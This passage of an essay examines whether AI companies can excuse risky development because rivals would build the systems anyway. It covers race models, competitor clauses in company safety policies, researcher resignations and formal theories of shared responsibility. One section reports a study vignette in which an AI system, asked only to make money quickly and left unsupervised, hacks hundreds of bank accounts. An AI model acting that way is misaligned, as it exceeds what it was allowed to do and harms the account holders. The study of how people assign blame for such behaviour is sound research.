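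Williams thought the premise was wrong because it makes George as responsible for what he fails to stop another chemist from doing as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. In Williams's view, a theory that requires him to drop it as soon as someone else's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome is an attack on his integrity. Williams did think integrity could be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

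Anyone who admires George's refusal also has to accept that weapons research goes faster because of it. That may be acceptable when a chemist could only have slowed one laboratory slightly. But if a company could lower the chance of human extinction by several percentage points, its founders' wish to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing would look like a poor reason for staying out of AI development. Williams's case is therefore strongest against a company whose claimed benefit is small or doubtful.

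Also, "no worse" only means no worse than refusing and doing nothing else. George could also refuse and tell a newspaper about the laboratory, or take the job and try to turn its work towards vaccines. Showing that accepting is better than one alternative doesn't show that it is better than the others.

### How people use the excuse

Two experiments have tested whether people behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech reported the first in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In the baseline condition, each participant decided alone whether to take 10 euros and have a mouse killed, or forgo the money and let it live. In the main condition, participants decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if anyone took the money.

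In the groups, a significantly larger share of participants chose killing. The researchers also asked participants how likely their own choice was to decide the outcome, and these beliefs explained much of the difference. A second experiment, with charitable donations in place of mice, gave the same result, and the effect grew when participants repeated the task.

The excuse is tempting because each person's prediction that someone else will take the money can be almost certain to come true. Suppose half of all people would take the money, and one person taking it is enough to kill all the mice in a group of eight. The chance that the other seven members all refuse is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, so each member can be over 99% sure that the mice will die anyway. If people decided alone, half the mice would live, but in groups of eight, all the mice die 255 times out of 256.

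Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else would do it in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared market situations where refusing to carry out a profitable but selfish act prevented it with ones where another participant could then carry it out. People were more willing to act selfishly when someone else could step in, but not if a social norm already condemned the act.

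Laboratory participants playing for small sums are in a very different position from company directors, and neither experiment can show whether the excuse is valid. But the second result suggests that norms can restrain people when their own reasoning does not. AI developers have few settled norms about when releasing a model is unacceptable, so they probably find the excuse more persuasive than, say, doctors would if asked to falsify a trial. A company that openly accepts the excuse may also weaken whatever norm exists.

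### How rivals respond

Competitors in a race watch and respond to each other, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the rival behaves the same way whatever the company does. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing.

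Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − d is larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is larger than d/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which nobody wants to overtake:

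**Leader's safety** = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8. Extra teams usually increase the danger because they shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. In this model, knowing more about everyone's capabilities can also raise the danger, since teams can then see exactly how much safety they must give up to win.

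We can use the model to work out what happens if one team drops out. The capability values below are invented, and enmity is 0.5 throughout. The last three columns give the winner's safety level.

| Capabilities of the three teams | All three race | Leader drops out | Second team drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Somebody builds the AI in every cell, so the first premise of the replaceability argument is always true, but the outcomes differ greatly. In the first row, the leader's departure makes the world safer because the team that takes over has a comfortable lead. In the second row, it leaves two evenly matched rivals, and safety falls sharply. In both rows, the second team makes the world safer by leaving, which is a problem for anyone who joins a race just behind the leader to make it safer.

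All the teams in the model share the same values, so it leaves out the possibility that one company is more careful than the others. It also covers only a single race, with no laws or treaties. Its treatment of enmity (e) is still useful. If a company thinks its rivals would use AI badly, that belief makes its own participation look valuable, but it also means a high e, which makes the race more dangerous by giving the company more reason to cut corners to stay ahead. This is close to Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic's distrust of its competitors.

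In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that mistreats Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, while making her safe and useful. The company might say that if it took the time to treat Emma well, less ethical rivals would capture the market and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that all act on it create the competition that each cites as its reason, and that competition would ease if they all ignored it. They add that the leading company has a special duty not to intensify the competition.

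They concede that this may not decisively defeat the rationale. That depends on whether rivals would respond to restraint. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, takes up this point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He considers the argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing but all would do better if none did, and that a company should therefore follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. He replies that some developers say they would race whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't linked to those of a company that reasons carefully, so its restraint wouldn't lead them to hold back.

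Carlsmith's reply is right about anyone who truly can't be moved, but a company's statement that it will never slow down is also a bargaining position. Even a company that would never stop might slow down, or test more, if its nearest rival did. Bradley and Saad need only this weaker response. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many leading developers can't be moved, and companies have an interest in exaggerating that number.

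### Safety researchers and the decision to stay

People who work at these companies face George's problem more directly than the companies do. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

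To compare accepting a job with refusing it, I have to consider both who would do the job, me or my replacement, and what the other would do instead. The older chemist doesn't tell George where the zealous chemist would go if George took the job. If he would go to another weapons laboratory, George's acceptance achieves much less than it seems to.

Carlsmith went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, partly because the work suited a philosopher and partly because he wanted to work directly on problems he had been writing about from a distance. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the only viable justification for developing superintelligence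 with present knowledge is that someone else will otherwise develop it, and the ordinary benefits of AI, such as medicine and economic growth, are not enough.

Carlsmith believed that Anthropic was net positive in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and he denied that this settled whether he should work there. In a long footnote, he reasons that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful institution does harm. A particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. Even then, it might be impermissible to join, either because some acts are wrong whatever their effects or because, as in Tallinn's case, one person's choice may be linked to those of others who reason similarly.

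Carlsmith left that last problem open. He relied on a fairly strong intuition that certain safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there. An intuition about people one likes and admires is weak evidence, and he admitted the need to correct for bias. The appeal to linked choices is also stronger than he allowed in the footnote. If a hundred thoughtful people reason as he did, Anthropic gains a hundred people who might otherwise have worked at universities, in governments or among its critics. He acknowledged that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic is a real drawback, and mostly accepted adding to it.

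One reader objected in the comments that the post read like a case against taking the job. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections and responses differently. The critic replied that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious option of opposing the company, and that with his abilities he could have worked as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator for an international treaty restraining Anthropic and everyone else. This is a little unfair, because Carlsmith did discuss whether people should pursue restraint from outside the companies, and argued that insiders can also promote it by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his own alternatives, so readers can't check whether it was his best choice.

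The debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. Nolan (2026) stresses in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Their endorsement shows that people can speak out without leaving, but not that they can change what the company builds.

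A month later the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but thought them insufficient because safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He also rejected each American company's claim that it must develop the technology first because only it would use the technology morally. In his view, none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He quoted Coxon's description of a mood of "almost resignation" among former colleagues, who accept the race as given and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

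Bengio was addressing a group, which changes the calculation. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers and could find 50 good replacements. If one researcher leaves, the company soon fills the post, so the marginal effect is small. If 150 leave, at least 100 posts stay empty. Each of the 150 can correctly say that their own departure would hardly matter, but it would be wrong to say this of all 150 departures together.

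The effect of the empty posts is less clear. They might embarrass the company, alarm its customers and persuade legislators to act. But the call is addressed to people who prioritise safety, and a company becomes more reckless without them, so it might carry on at the same speed with fewer people checking its models. Bengio's call would be safer if researchers who make models more capable left as well. He offers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in the autumn of 2026. He has a stake in the answer because he is recruiting for his own organisation, but a funded post elsewhere also raises the value of leaving. Benton instead joined METR to assess the companies from outside.

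### Competitor clauses

Several developers have written a version of the replaceability argument into their safety policies. These competitor clauses let a company relax its safeguards or commitments in response to what rivals do, on the reasoning that one company's precautions do little good if another sells an equally dangerous model without them.

OpenAI added such a clause in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) said the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards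 stronger than the competitor's. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a list of things Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the second list if other developers don't. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many people had still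 read the commitments as binding.

*Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, the July 2026 version that was still in force in December, justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Whether a company should stop alone in such circumstances depends on which outcome is the lesser evil, but Anthropic has already made its own commitments in the policy.

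Anthropic's policy requires a fuller public report if the company decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that it adds relatively little to that risk. The report must describe how Anthropic's models and protections compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic may redact trade secrets from the public version.

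Google DeepMind's clause is the least specific. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the industry as a whole, because they achieve little unless all relevant developers use them. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Company | Trigger | What the company may do | What it must disclose |
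|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area, but keep them stronger than the rival's | That it is making the change, with information to support its claim to be safer than the rival |
| Anthropic | None needed to continue; extra duties begin if it defends continuing by its small share of a high industry-wide risk | Go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Comparison with rivals, its role in the decision, expected benefits, and efforts to warn the public and seek regulation |
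| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting some measures | Nothing specific to this case |

OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay above the rival's, so the minimum depends on what the rival does. Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum, but it requires much more explanation. It also commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic is close to a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match them.

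A close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation people worry about most, falls between these two cases. Neither promise applies then, and neither applies if Anthropic can't tell how far along its rivals are or how well they protect their models. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had mixed views on the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also feared that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had forecast that rivals would lack strong protections, and if they did so, its decision to act on that forecast would have brought it closer to being true.

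### How small additions become a large risk

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems impose relatively little risk given the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. OpenAI's test requires that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it also uses what rivals have already released as the baseline. A company applying either test can assess its own contribution accurately while total risk keeps rising.

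Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1%, and five companies each release four models a year. Each release adds 0.1 percentage points, which each company honestly calls small. After twenty releases the chance is 3%. No company decided to triple the risk, because each treated the earlier releases as part of the background when it made a new one. This case is like Glover's bandits, and his reply applies here too. Every company has added 0.4 points over the year, whether or not anyone would notice that amount alone.

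If companies instead judge an addition by its size relative to the existing risk, the total rises more slowly at first and then faster. If they accept any release that increases the current risk by up to 5%, and each release raises it by the full 5%, a 1% chance grows to 1% × 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7%, after twenty releases. After forty it is about 7%, compared with 5% if every release adds 0.1 percentage points. The first release adds 0.05 points and the fortieth adds about 0.34, because this standard lets a company add more risk and still call its share marginal when others have already created more.

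Sometimes a later release adds no risk. If terrorists need only one unguarded model to help them make a weapon, the first such model might add 3 points to the risk and the second none. The company that releases the second can truthfully say that it made no difference. But the first company can now say the same about leaving its own model unguarded, because restoring the safeguards would only send the terrorists to the second. Each company's marginal effect is now zero, yet the extra 3 points remain until both restore their safeguards. Judging each company separately by its marginal effect can therefore allow safeguards to be removed and then give no company a reason to restore them.

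A limit on the total would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the permitted amount among the companies, and no company can impose a division on the others. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, it has promised to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk, which would at least tell the public how large that background risk has become.

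## Responsibility when several companies could each cause the harm

Suppose that companies A, B and C each release an unguarded model in the same week. Terrorists use all three to plan an attack, but any one of the models would have been enough. If one company had held back its model, the attack would still have happened, so each company's marginal effect was zero. If a company is responsible only for the difference it made, then none of the three is responsible, even though there would have been no attack if they had all held back.

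This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to bring about the same outcome. Such cases are a problem for the counterfactual comparative account of harm, according to which an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. The account applies the idea of marginal effect to one person's well-being, and it implies that none of the three companies harmed the victims. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a new article by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, describes such accounts as dominant despite many objections.

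Preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before a second cause can, raises a similar problem. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Now suppose that only A releases its model, terrorists use it in an attack, and B then cancels the equally dangerous release it had planned for the next day. A can say that the victims would have died anyway, which is the replaceability argument made after the event. But A is plainly the company that armed the terrorists, since B released nothing.

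One response is to change the definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* notes that similar examples long ago persuaded philosophers that a cause need not make a difference to the outcome. It defines harm using causal models, which record how the outcome actually came about. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead revises the comparison to give priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) kept the comparative definition but argued that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if it harms no one.

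### What the companies do together

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit imagines that X and Y both shoot him, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, so on the comparative account neither harms him. But an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together kill him, and A, B and C together make the attack possible, so each of them acts wrongly.

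Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in the three-company case is A, B and C. Without this limit, the group could also include a maker of chess programs that has done nothing wrong, because there would have been no attack if all four companies had acted differently.

Two of his other examples show how much depends on what each party would have done otherwise. In the first, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y would have killed him even without the poison, so he would have lived only if both had acted differently, and both act wrongly. In the second, Y knows about the poison and saves another person's life in a way that also kills Parfit at once. Y does this only because Parfit is about to die anyway. Parfit would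 have lived if X had not poisoned him, so the smallest group is X alone, and Parfit thought Y did the right thing.

A company that builds a dangerous system only because a rival has already made disaster certain, and does some good by building it, is like Y in the second example. A company that would have built the system whatever its rivals did is like Y in the first, so the developers Carlsmith mentioned, who say they would race regardless of what others do, can't use this excuse. A company that only thinks disaster is likely can't use it either, because Y in the second example knows that Parfit is about to die.

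Parfit's rule is hard to apply when more people act than are needed. In one example, five people stand on a platform, and their combined weight raises a lift that saves a hundred miners, but four people would have been enough. The miners would have died only if at least two of the five had stayed away. Because it could have been any two, there is no single smallest group. The same problem arises if the terrorists need two models and three companies each release one.

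### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test in 1985 that doesn't require a smallest group. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), and that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had earlier developed a largely identical test. A's release and the other things the attack needed, such as the terrorists and their laboratory, form a set that is sufficient for an attack. Without A's release, the rest of the set is not enough, so A's release is a cause. The same reasoning makes B's and C's releases causes too.

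Preemption is harder for the test to handle. Suppose A's model leads to the attack and B releases a similar one a week later. B's release, the terrorists and the laboratory also seem to form a sufficient set, but B's model came too late to cause the attack. We can require the set to have actually produced the attack, but then we seem to need to know what caused the attack before we can apply the test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, regarded Wright's analysis as the most successful of its time and focused their critique on preemption and the meaning of "sufficient".

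The test also identifies too many causes to settle who is to blame. The laboratory's landlord, for example, may have supplied a necessary element of the set without knowing what the tenants were doing. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) therefore treats causation, legal responsibility and liability as separate issues.

A cause can also matter more or less. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by asking how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the act:

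**Degree of responsibility** = 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of such changes

If the act was not a cause, its degree is 0. For the attack to depend on A, both B and C would have to hold back, so k is 2 and A's degree is 1/3. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

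These degrees need not add up to 1. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have degrees that add up to 6, and the eleven voters in the 11–0 election have degrees that add up to a little under 2. The measure also doesn't always reflect the size of a party's contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which two people control blocks of votes and can split them. A person with one vote can have a degree of 1/2 even if the other has a thousand. Likewise, a start-up whose model reached a few hundred people could have the same degree as a company whose model reached a billion, because k is the number of parties that would have to change, not how much each of them did.

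### What a company knows when it decides

All these figures describe the attack after it has happened. To judge blame, Chockler and Halpern average an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Each knows that only one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

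Suppose that A, before releasing its model, thinks each of its two rivals has a 50% chance of releasing one, and that the rivals decide independently of each other and of A. There is a 25% chance that both release, in which case A's degree of responsibility would be 1/3; a 50% chance that exactly one does, in which case it would be 1/2; and a 25% chance that neither does, in which case it would be 1. A's degree of blame is the probability-weighted average, 7/12, or about 58%.

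A's expected marginal effect isn't zero either. There is a 25% chance that A will be the only company to release, in which case the attack depends on its model. If the attack would kill a million people, A's release adds 250,000 expected deaths. If each rival is 90% likely to release, the chance that A will be alone falls to 1%, but its release still adds 10,000 expected deaths. Parfit considered it another mistake to ignore such small chances. If there were many nuclear reactors, each with many parts, engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of a catastrophic failure would soon cause a catastrophe.

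A company that says its release changed nothing is often relying on hindsight, because it could rarely have been sure, when it decided to release, that its rivals would release too.

### Dividing the total

None of the methods so far divides a total among the companies. Economists and computer scientists often do this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. A company's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the companies could join one at a time.

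The three companies can release in six different orders. In each order, the first release makes the attack possible and the next two add nothing. Each company comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) supports dividing a group's blame this way with three conditions. The shares should add up to the whole, renaming the parties should not change anyone's share, and if a party adds more to every group's blame in one situation than in another, it should get more blame in the first. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends these methods by assigning responsibility to individual parties when outcomes depend partly on chance, as they do in AI development.

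The table applies each method to three identical companies that have all released a model, depending on how many models the terrorists needed.

| Models needed | Effect of removing one company | Parfit's smallest group | Wright's test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | All three | All are causes | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Two | None | Any two | All are causes | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
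| Three | Prevents the attack | Any one | All are causes | 1 each | 1/3 each |

In the bottom row, any company could have prevented the attack by itself. The degree of responsibility rises accordingly, but each company's Shapley value stays at a third because it only divides the total, and the companies are still alike.

The same questions arise with good outcomes. Suppose a pause in AI development would raise the chance of a good future by 12 percentage points, but only if A, B and C all join. Removing any one company loses all 12 points, so simple removal credits each with 12, or 36 in total, even though the pause adds only 12. In the Shapley calculation, the last company to join adds all 12 points. Each company is last in two of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 4 points.

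The shares are unequal when the companies' roles differ. Suppose the pause works if A and at least one of the others join, and all three join. A makes the difference whenever it joins second or third, which is four of the six possible orders, so its share is 8 of the 12 points. B makes the difference only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each gets 2. Under simple removal, A would get all 12 points and the other two none, even though A needed one of them to achieve the pause.

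### Why shares are a poor guide to choice

A company deciding what to do needs to know what will change if it acts, and its share of the credit can mislead it about that. Parfit illustrates this with a hundred trapped miners. Suppose four other people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to save all the miners, and I could save ten other people elsewhere. If I join the four, my equal share of the credit is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners would have lived without my help, so the ten people die needlessly.

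An equal share can also be too low. Suppose the platform needs exactly four people, including me, to save a hundred lives, and I could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Leaving would save those fifty but let the hundred die, yet it would look better than staying if I counted only my equal share of twenty-five. Parfit concluded that each of the four saves a hundred lives with the help of the others, and that there is nothing wrong with giving each full credit.

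The Shapley value gives the same equal shares in both cases, because the rescuers are interchangeable. A company that used it to decide whether to pause would make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C are sure to pause if A does, and A could instead do safety work worth 6 points that would be impossible during a pause. A's share of the credit for the pause is only 4 points, so A would choose the safety work, and the world would be 6 points worse off.

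Defenders of shared credit reply that assigning blame and choosing an act are different tasks. An inquiry after a disaster may need shares of blame that add up to the whole, while a company's board needs to compare what would happen under each option. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) similarly separates backward-looking responsibility, for how events actually went, from forward-looking responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say that their measures leave out intentions and alternative actions. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether dropping the bombs was wrong, we must also ask what else he could have done.

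I find this reply mostly convincing. It means that each of three companies can correctly credit its own choice with 12 points of benefit, and the only mistake would be to add these up, as a funder who counted 36 points would. But the two tasks aren't fully separate, since companies can foresee how others will assign blame. A company that expects to bear a third of the blame for a disaster has less reason to hold back than one that expects to bear all of it.

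Comparing what each company's choice changes is also not enough when companies need to coordinate. If pausing alone achieves nothing, all three may carry on, and each has made the best choice given what the others do. Parfit thought a person in this position may still have failed to do what they ought. In his view, they should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded the group to do so if they could.

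### When nobody could have prevented the harm

Some recent formal work defines responsibility more strictly, so that a party is responsible for an outcome only if it could have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. A responsibility gap is a set of outcomes for which no single party is responsible in this sense.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine three factories, A, B and C, that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant beside a river where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If they all decide at once, none can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible when they die. If the factories decide in that order, and each knows what the earlier ones did, responsibility returns in stages:

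- If A and B hold back and C pollutes, C is responsible, because it could have saved the fish.
- If A holds back and B pollutes, nobody could have guaranteed that the fish would live. But B could have made sure that C would be responsible if they died, so B has second-order responsibility.
- If A pollutes, A has third-order responsibility, because it could have prevented a situation in which nobody was responsible even at the second order.

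Jiang and Naumov prove that when any number of parties each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level. But if A pollutes first and two others follow, only A is responsible at any level, while Parfit would say that all three act wrongly if each would have polluted anyway. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, a company could therefore escape responsibility by waiting for a rival to release a dangerous model first. The proof also assumes that each party acts once in a fixed order, which isn't true of AI companies because they release models repeatedly.

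Deciding in a fixed order doesn't always remove the first-order gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a US state where a clemency board and the governor must both agree before a prisoner on death row is spared. If the board decides first and refuses, neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would be spared. Likewise, if a pause needs every company's consent and the first company to answer refuses, no company could have guaranteed the pause, including the one that refused.

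Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone can see the earlier moves, someone is responsible for every outcome, good or bad, only if each possible course of events includes a point at which one party could have forced either result. They call this an elected dictatorship. In their example, a dean who can settle a question alone hands it to a committee and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. A government with the power to stop all three companies would likewise be responsible for the attack if it left the decision to them.

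Requiring a guarantee makes responsibility gaps very common, because hardly any company can guarantee anything about how AI turns out. A company that could have halved the risk of the attack, but not eliminated it, would not be responsible for the attack in this sense. The results are more useful for designing institutions than for excusing companies.

### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people assign responsibility when an AI system does harm. For the experiment that included a developer, they recruited 160 people from the UK and the US and analysed the answers of 159. Each participant read one of two stories about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts.

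In the first story, which 81 people read, a malicious user orders the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the second, which 78 people read, the user only asks the system to "generate money quickly" and leaves it unsupervised, and the system hacks the accounts without being told to. This developer had not done enough security testing. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how likely the harm would have been without that party's contribution. A low score on that question means participants thought the party made a big difference.

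| Story | Party | Cause | Blame | Could foresee the harm | Likelihood of harm without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | User | 86 | 88 | 71 | 59 |
| | AI system | 54 | 49 | 53 | 24 |
| | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 29 |
| AI system chooses to hack | User | 38 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| | AI system | 73 | 68 | 61 | 19 |
| | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 | 28 |

In the first story, participants blamed the user most, although they thought the user made the least difference. They may have assumed that somebody else would have given the same order. In the second, they blamed the developer most, although they thought the AI system made somewhat more difference to how likely the harm was. They blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a warning or failed to test properly.

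Participants evidently did not assign blame by the difference each party made. Carro and Lagnado think intention, autonomy and whether the party was human all affected the judgments. The question about difference was also ambiguous, because removing the developer's contribution could mean that the system didn't exist or that the developer tested it properly.

Some evidence suggests that people divide blame among the parties involved. In an earlier experiment without the developer, participants gave the user 50 points of blame when the AI system chose to hack. When the story included the developer, participants gave the user 36 points, even though the user now also left the system unsupervised and participants did not have to divide a fixed total. Ratings of the AI system did not change significantly. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the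 1/(k + 1) measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, but the formula does not explain why adding a party would reduce blame for the user and not for the AI system.

The first story comes closest to the argument about AI companies, because its developer was trying to outpace competitors. Participants still gave that developer 78 points of blame. But they weren't told that a competitor would otherwise have released an equally dangerous system, so they never had to consider the excuse companies rely on most.

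## The best available action and what counts as available

To measure how far a company falls short of its best available action, a critic has to specify that action. For the invented company in the first section, the gap was 8 percentage points if the best action gave an 80% chance of a good outcome, and 3 points if it gave a 75% chance. Critics can widen the gap by adding better options to the set of available actions, and the company can close it by removing them.

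A company may rule out an option because it lacks the money or legal power to take it. In other cases, it could take the option but would certainly abandon it partway through, or it couldn't have known when it decided that the option would turn out best. A company that doesn't distinguish between these limits can make unwillingness or uncertainty look like inability.

### Money, contracts and law

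Some actions are unavailable to a company, such as renting computers it can't pay for or making promises on behalf of its rivals. Most of the limits that companies cite only make an action less attractive. For example, if a company pauses, investors who dislike the pause may refuse to put in more money, and customers may leave. These losses belong in the estimate of how good a pause would be. If the company treats the pause as unavailable instead, nobody weighs the losses against the benefits. How much sacrifice morality can require of a company is a separate question.

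The law sometimes rules out an option. Rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Shareholders' interests rule out far fewer options, at least for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

Companies also create some of their own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Investors who buy on that basis will expect growth, so pausing will probably be harder after the sale.

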